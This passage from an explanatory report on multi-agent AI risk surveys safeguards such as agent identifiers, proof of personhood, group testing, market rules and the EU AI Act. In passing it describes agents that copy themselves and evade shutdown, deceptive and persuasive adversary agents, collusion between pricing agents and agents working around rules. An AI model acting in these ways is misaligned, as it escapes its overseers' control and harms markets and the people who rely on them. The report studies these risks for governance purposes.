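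Simulations can't yet fill this gap. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) reports that simulated human institutions reach a point of no return in 15 to 20 years without safeguards, and in 25 to 35 years with some of the standard ones. But Sahoo's argument already treats recovery as infeasible below a certain level of institutional capacity. The simulation estimates how soon institutions would reach that level under its assumptions, and isn't evidence that the level exists.

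None of the six cases involves an irreversible loss. ICML deleted reviews that broke its rules, RealPage had to change its software, and Moltbook's operator changed how agents behaved by editing a file. An institution that tried and failed to take important decisions back from AI, despite having public support and enough money, would be stronger evidence for the fifth premise.

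## Safeguards that have been proposed or tried

Many responses in the six cases dealt with one participant at a time, for example by fining a lawyer or deleting a peer review. A structural risk needs a safeguard that changes conditions for every participant, so someone must have authority over all of them or be able to win their agreement. Whether anyone can do this for AI agents depends on where the agents interact.

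### One organisation, agreed partners and open networks

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent systems by the rules that any two interacting agents share. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared this framework for the Australian government in August 2026 as a sequel to its 2025 report on agents inside a single organisation.

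| Where agents meet | Who sets the rules | Risks that become important | Who can apply safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one organisation | That organisation | Errors that spread from agent to agent, false agreement | The organisation |
| Among agreed partners | The partners, or a platform they all use | Collusion, overuse of shared resources, terms with different meanings | Each organisation for its own agents, and the partners or platform for the rest |
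| On an open network | Nobody | Fake identities, captured rating systems, agents that copy themselves and evade shutdown | Each organisation for its own agents, and voluntary cooperation for the rest |

The risks accumulate as systems expand from agents within one organisation to agents across several, while each organisation controls less of the system. For example, a hospital's stock agent might ask its payment agent to order gloves. The hospital can require a form with fields for quantity and delivery date, so that the payment agent doesn't guess a missing date. A form isn't enough when the hospital's agent deals with a supplier's agent, because one may read "deadline" as the day the gloves leave the warehouse and the other as the day they arrive, so the two organisations have to agree on the meaning. They may also want a cooling-off period, since the hospital can't reverse an order by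 itself once the supplier has acted on it.

On an open network, the hospital's agent may meet a supplier that nobody can vouch for. Reid and colleagues describe two ways for the hospital to take part. It can tightly limit what its agent may do, which makes the agent safer but less useful. Or it can let the agent act more freely and rely on shared systems for checking identities and reputations, but these systems are run by others and are mostly immature.

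An organisation can move down the table without noticing. For example, a shop that built its chat service for human customers starts dealing with outside agents as soon as some customers use their own agents to contact it.

The framework is most useful for showing who can act. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because much of the research it cites demonstrates failures, often in simulations, without measuring how much a safeguard reduces them. It also excludes gradual disempowerment.

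### Agent identifiers and activity records

An agent identifier links an agent to the person or organisation responsible for it. An issuer gives the responsible party a signed digital credential, and other agents check the signature before dealing with that party's agent. An activity record shows what the agent did. When two organisations' agents interact, each organisation signs the record of its own agent's actions, and an investigator can combine the two records. Each entry can include a short code computed from the previous entry, so changing an old entry makes the later codes wrong and reveals the tampering.

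These tools help when a harm has no visible source. In the earlier example of an unofficial social score, correcting one agency's record left the ratings at two others unchanged. If the agents had labelled each rating with its origin, the other agencies could have found and revised the ratings that depended on the mistake. Reid and colleagues recommend such labels mainly for tracing malicious instructions, but the labels would work for honest errors too.

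Payment companies already use agent identifiers. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets merchants and banks recognise that an agent made a purchase for the cardholder. This shows that identifiers are practical on a network whose operator can set conditions for joining. On an open network, there is no obvious organisation to issue an identifier to an agent that somebody runs on a home computer, and nobody can make the owner get one.

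Withdrawing permission is harder than granting it. In one of the framework's examples, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 partway through a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company can fix this by making the agent check the limit again before it commits. But on an open network, no one can reliably tell every possible trading partner that a credential is no longer valid. Issuers can make credentials expire quickly, though this suits agents doing short tasks better than agents that run for months.

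A signature shows that an organisation stands by its record, but the record may still be false. Accurate records would let the ten overbooked skin clinics see why their calendars were full, but would not identify a culprit, because every assistant followed its user's instructions.

Detailed records can also do harm. They might reveal a patient's illness or a company's suppliers, and a government could use them to watch people through their agents. One compromise is for each organisation to keep its own records and open them only after a complaint. This protects privacy better than a central database, but makes it harder to notice a pattern that spans many organisations.

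### Proof that an account belongs to a person

One person could register a thousand agents under different names and make them appear independent, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Proof of personhood is meant to prevent this by giving each person at most one basic credential and linking all of that person's accounts or agents to it. A website can then count people instead of accounts. This directly addresses synthetic consensus and faked reputations, but it would do little about the growth in job applications or court filings, since real people send those.

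The credential doesn't have to reveal a name. An issuer could check someone's passport once and place a secret key on their phone. For each website, the phone would compute a different code and a mathematical proof that the code came from a valid key. The code for a given site would never change, so the site could refuse a second account, but two sites could not match their users by comparing codes.

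People would still lose some anonymity. A site could link everything a person had ever posted there, because the code never changes. A whistleblower could not open a fresh account for a single disclosure, and a wrongly banned user could not start again. People would also have to trust the issuer not to keep or leak information about them.

How many people a credential requirement excludes depends on what the issuer accepts as proof. Suppose 10,000 residents take part in an online consultation and an operator adds 2,000 fake accounts, or 17% of the total. The council then requires a credential based on a passport or driving licence. This excludes 400 residents who have neither, and the operator pays 200 others to use theirs. The operator's share falls to 2% of the remaining 9,600 accounts. But if the 400 excluded residents are mostly poor people or recent migrants, the consultation could be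 less representative of the town even though the operator controls far fewer accounts.

Reid and colleagues compare proof of personhood with existing checks based on state documents, phone numbers and credit cards, which they say are not easy to scale. Puzzles designed to be hard for computers don't require documents, but capable agents increasingly solve them. It seems safer to require proof of personhood only where the number of people matters, such as for signing a petition but not for joining a discussion. Even an optional badge has a drawback, because readers may start to ignore anyone without it.

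### Tests of whole groups of agents

Population-level testing means running many agents in a shared simulation and examining what the group does. Reid and colleagues suggest that partner organisations test their agents together in a joint environment. An organisation that doesn't know which agents its own will meet can instead build a range of plausible ones, though the result then depends on how well it guesses.

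Testers can also plant a hostile agent in a group. In one experiment that Reid and colleagues cite, a single persuasive adversary reduced the accuracy of a group of debating agents by 10 to 40 percentage points. In another, agents played a version of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify hidden deceivers. The deceivers won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. Testing each agent alone on factual questions probably would not have revealed either weakness.

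A test with no failures can still miss a failure rate that matters at scale. If 300 simulated negotiations all go well, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a system with that rate would pass 300 tests in a row about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). At a million negotiations a day, a 1% rate means 10,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that real conditions match the test, which may stop being true once people use the agents. A restaurant-booking agent might pass a test against a handful of rivals, then compete with dozens for the same tables six months later.

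Joint testing could also make collusion easier, because competitors who test their pricing agents together may learn each other's strategies. An independent tester that kept the agents' behaviour confidential would reduce this risk, but the companies would have to trust it.

Better test environments are one aim of a research call described in Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). The company announced up to $10 million in June 2026 with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, supported by Google.org. The call has four areas:

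- realistic and reproducible environments for testing groups of agents
- the science of agent networks, including how new abilities emerge and how networks fail
- the security of systems that handle agents' identities, reputations and commitments
- methods to monitor agents in use and limit the harm they do collectively

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* offers each project up to $1 million over one to two years. The budget would cover ten grants of that size, or about 33 of $300,000. The fund's partners expect market forces to solve some of the problems and want to fund work on those that companies would neglect. Applications closed on 8 August, with decisions due in autumn. No awards seemed to have been publicly announced by mid-November 2026, and most findings are unlikely before late 2027.

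### Rules for the places where agents meet

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is one of the papers that inspired the call. It concerns the possibility that highly capable AI will first appear as a network of specialised agents rather than a single powerful system. For instance, one agent might find flaws in software, another write code to exploit them, and a third rent the computers to run it. A developer who tested each agent separately might find nothing alarming, even though the three together could carry out a cyberattack.

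Tomašev and colleagues want to govern the network of agents as well as each agent. They propose markets, partly or fully separated from the wider economy, in which agents trade under common rules. Reid and colleagues draw on this proposal and a related paper by Tomašev to suggest several safeguards. The market's operator could map which agents influence which others and look for places where abilities are concentrating. It could use prices, quotas or rationing to protect a shared resource. If overall use became dangerous, the operator could first slow the agents' requests and then pause the whole system, much as stock exchanges halt trading.

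Common rules matter because restraint can be a disadvantage. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine 100 fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that ignore the warning return with a catch. Training more captains to care about whales would help, but it would not remove the reward for ignoring the warning.

A rule can remove such a reward for everyone at once. At the ten skin clinics, a shared calendar could limit each patient to one booking at a time. Patients would lose nothing by following the rule because nobody else could overbook either. But a patient with a good reason to hold a backup appointment could no longer do so.

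Requiring a delay can weaken or strengthen price competition, depending on whom the delay restricts. If customers' agents all switch to the cheapest electricity company on the same day, and it raises its price to cope with demand, the agents will all leave again. A delay on switching would calm these swings, but a company would also gain customers more slowly after a price cut and so have less reason to make one. A delay on companies' price changes would instead let a company that cut its price keep the advantage for longer, which should make tacit collusion harder.

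Some evidence for such rules comes from outside AI. Communities have sustained shared resources through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that grow with repeated violations, and stock exchanges have long used trading halts. But AI agents may find ways around a rule faster than people do. Reid and colleagues report that nobody has yet deployed at scale the decentralised governance systems that Tomašev and colleagues propose.

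These rules also give the operator a lot of power. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the exact conditions for an automatic slowdown so that agents can't exploit them. A business that loses a day's sales to such a slowdown would struggle to show that the operator had applied the rule unfairly. An independent auditor could check the hidden conditions, though the business would have to rely on the auditor's word. On an open network, however, no operator can pause all the connected platforms, and one that tried might be liable for the losses.

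### How a verification system can be captured

Agents use identity and reputation systems to decide whom to trust, so anyone who wants to be trusted has a reason to manipulate those systems. Suppose 50 real customers give a supplier an average rating of 3 out of 5. The supplier's agent then registers 200 false customers who each give it a 5, raising the average to 4.6. If the system could detect that one person controlled all 200, it could count them as a single rating, and the average would be 3.04. This protection depends on the identity system being secure, because a supplier that could obtain 200 false credentials would have a rating of 4.6 again.

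Capture can happen without fraud, because a supplier with a good early reputation attracts more customers, who leave more ratings, and so it may stay ahead of a better newcomer. Reid and colleagues also cite evidence that language models give too much weight to praise when they pass on information about others' reputations. They recommend that a reputation system encourage negative reports and be open to audit. As of August 2026, they knew of no working system that met these conditions and also resisted Sybil attacks.

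Agents may increasingly build the infrastructure too. Reid and colleagues cite a study of tools that agents can find and use online, which found that the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. AI authorship is not evidence of tampering, and people presumably requested many of these tools. But as agents write more of the tools that other agents depend on, people may be less likely to notice one that secretly favours a particular seller.

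People can also capture these systems. A company that both issues identities and sells agents could make registration easier for its own customers, and a government could refuse credentials to its critics. Having several independent issuers would limit this power, but a network that accepts all of them is only as secure as its least careful issuer. If four issuers check passports and a fifth accepts any email address, an attacker will use the fifth.

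Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding may be best placed to build an identity system for agents, but none had taken on the task. They use Let's Encrypt as their model, a free service that issues the certificates websites need for encrypted connections. These certificates mainly show that someone controls a web address, whereas an agent's credential would have to identify who is responsible for the agent. That requires more checking and gives the issuer more power.

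### What the EU AI Act asks of model providers

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to manage "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Providers must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce possible systemic risks from its development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

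These duties have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean something different from structural risk. It ties the term to the capabilities of powerful models and to large-scale effects, but structural harm can come from very simple programs. For example, the Q-learning programs that kept prices high in simulated markets would fall far below the Act's threshold.

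The duties also apply to each company separately. If three shops use pricing agents built on models from three providers, these duties don't require anyone to test the three agents together. The providers probably couldn't do this anyway, because they don't know what instructions the shops have given their agents.

The EU's AI Act partly addresses interactions between AI systems. Providers have to consider risks from the use of their models, and a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act lists collusion and poor coordination with other AI systems among the tendencies they should consider. Other laws cover some of the settings where AI systems interact. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires very large online platforms to assess risks to public debate, including those from fake or automated accounts. The main gap is in cases that no platform or market regulator is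 monitoring. The European Commission's AI Office could look for patterns across the incident reports it receives from all the providers, but those reports cover only harms that somebody has recognised as incidents.

### Acting early or waiting

Supporters of early action argue that shared safeguards are easiest to build before people depend on alternatives. Reid and colleagues expect identity systems, monitoring and network-wide halts to become expensive or impossible to add once many agents operate on open networks. Bariach calls for investing as seriously in the conditions under which agents interact as in the behaviour of individual models. The case for acting early is stronger when erosion is gradual, because there may never be a disaster that makes the need for action obvious.

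The history of Let's Encrypt shows that people can add an important piece of infrastructure late. It began issuing certificates in 2015, about two decades after encrypted web connections appeared, and spread very widely. But it worked with a standard that browsers and websites already shared, which suggests that early agreement on standards makes later improvements easier.

One argument for waiting is that the technology changes quickly. Several proposed safeguards rely on people reading an agent's reasoning in ordinary language, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that future models may not reason this way. A law could still require companies to check this text after it had stopped being informative. Detailed rules can also protect the largest companies, which can afford to comply. Some fears have also been exaggerated so far. AI swarms had little visible effect on the 2026 US midterms,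 and federal courts have coped with more self-represented cases.

This conflict is often called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but by the time they know what to change, it has become hard to change.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Imagine that a safeguard costs 10 units to build now or 40 in five years, and that going without it until then does 5 units of harm. Waiting costs 45. Acting now costs 10 if the design is right. If it is wrong, society still suffers the harm and later pays 40 for a replacement, for a total of 55. Let $q$ be the chance that the early design is wrong. Acting now is cheaper on average if

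$$10(1-q) + 55q < 45,$$

so it is worthwhile unless $q$ is above about 78%. But if a wrong design also costs 60 to remove, the total for a wrong early design rises to 115, and acting now is worthwhile only if $q$ is below one third. The same limit of one third applies if removal is free but the safeguard would cost only 10 to build later. Early action is therefore most attractive when delay makes a safeguard much more expensive and a mistake is easy to undo.

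By this standard, measurement is the best safeguard to start early. A journal that records how many errors its reviewers catch loses little if it never needs the figures, but it can't go back and collect them later. Agreed formats for agents' activity records are also fairly easy to revise. A compulsory identity system is much riskier, because people may not be able to regain their anonymity, and governments and companies may find new uses for the system that they don't want to give up.

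Rules for markets and platforms fall in between. A regulator could try a rule on one platform first, or give it an expiry date so that lawmakers have to review it. This makes a bad rule easier to remove, but it also gives companies that dislike a good rule a reason to wait it out. Waiting for more evidence before acting has a similar weakness unless someone decides in advance what evidence would be enough. A court system, for instance, could commit to a review if the typical time to resolve a case rose 20% above its 2025 level.
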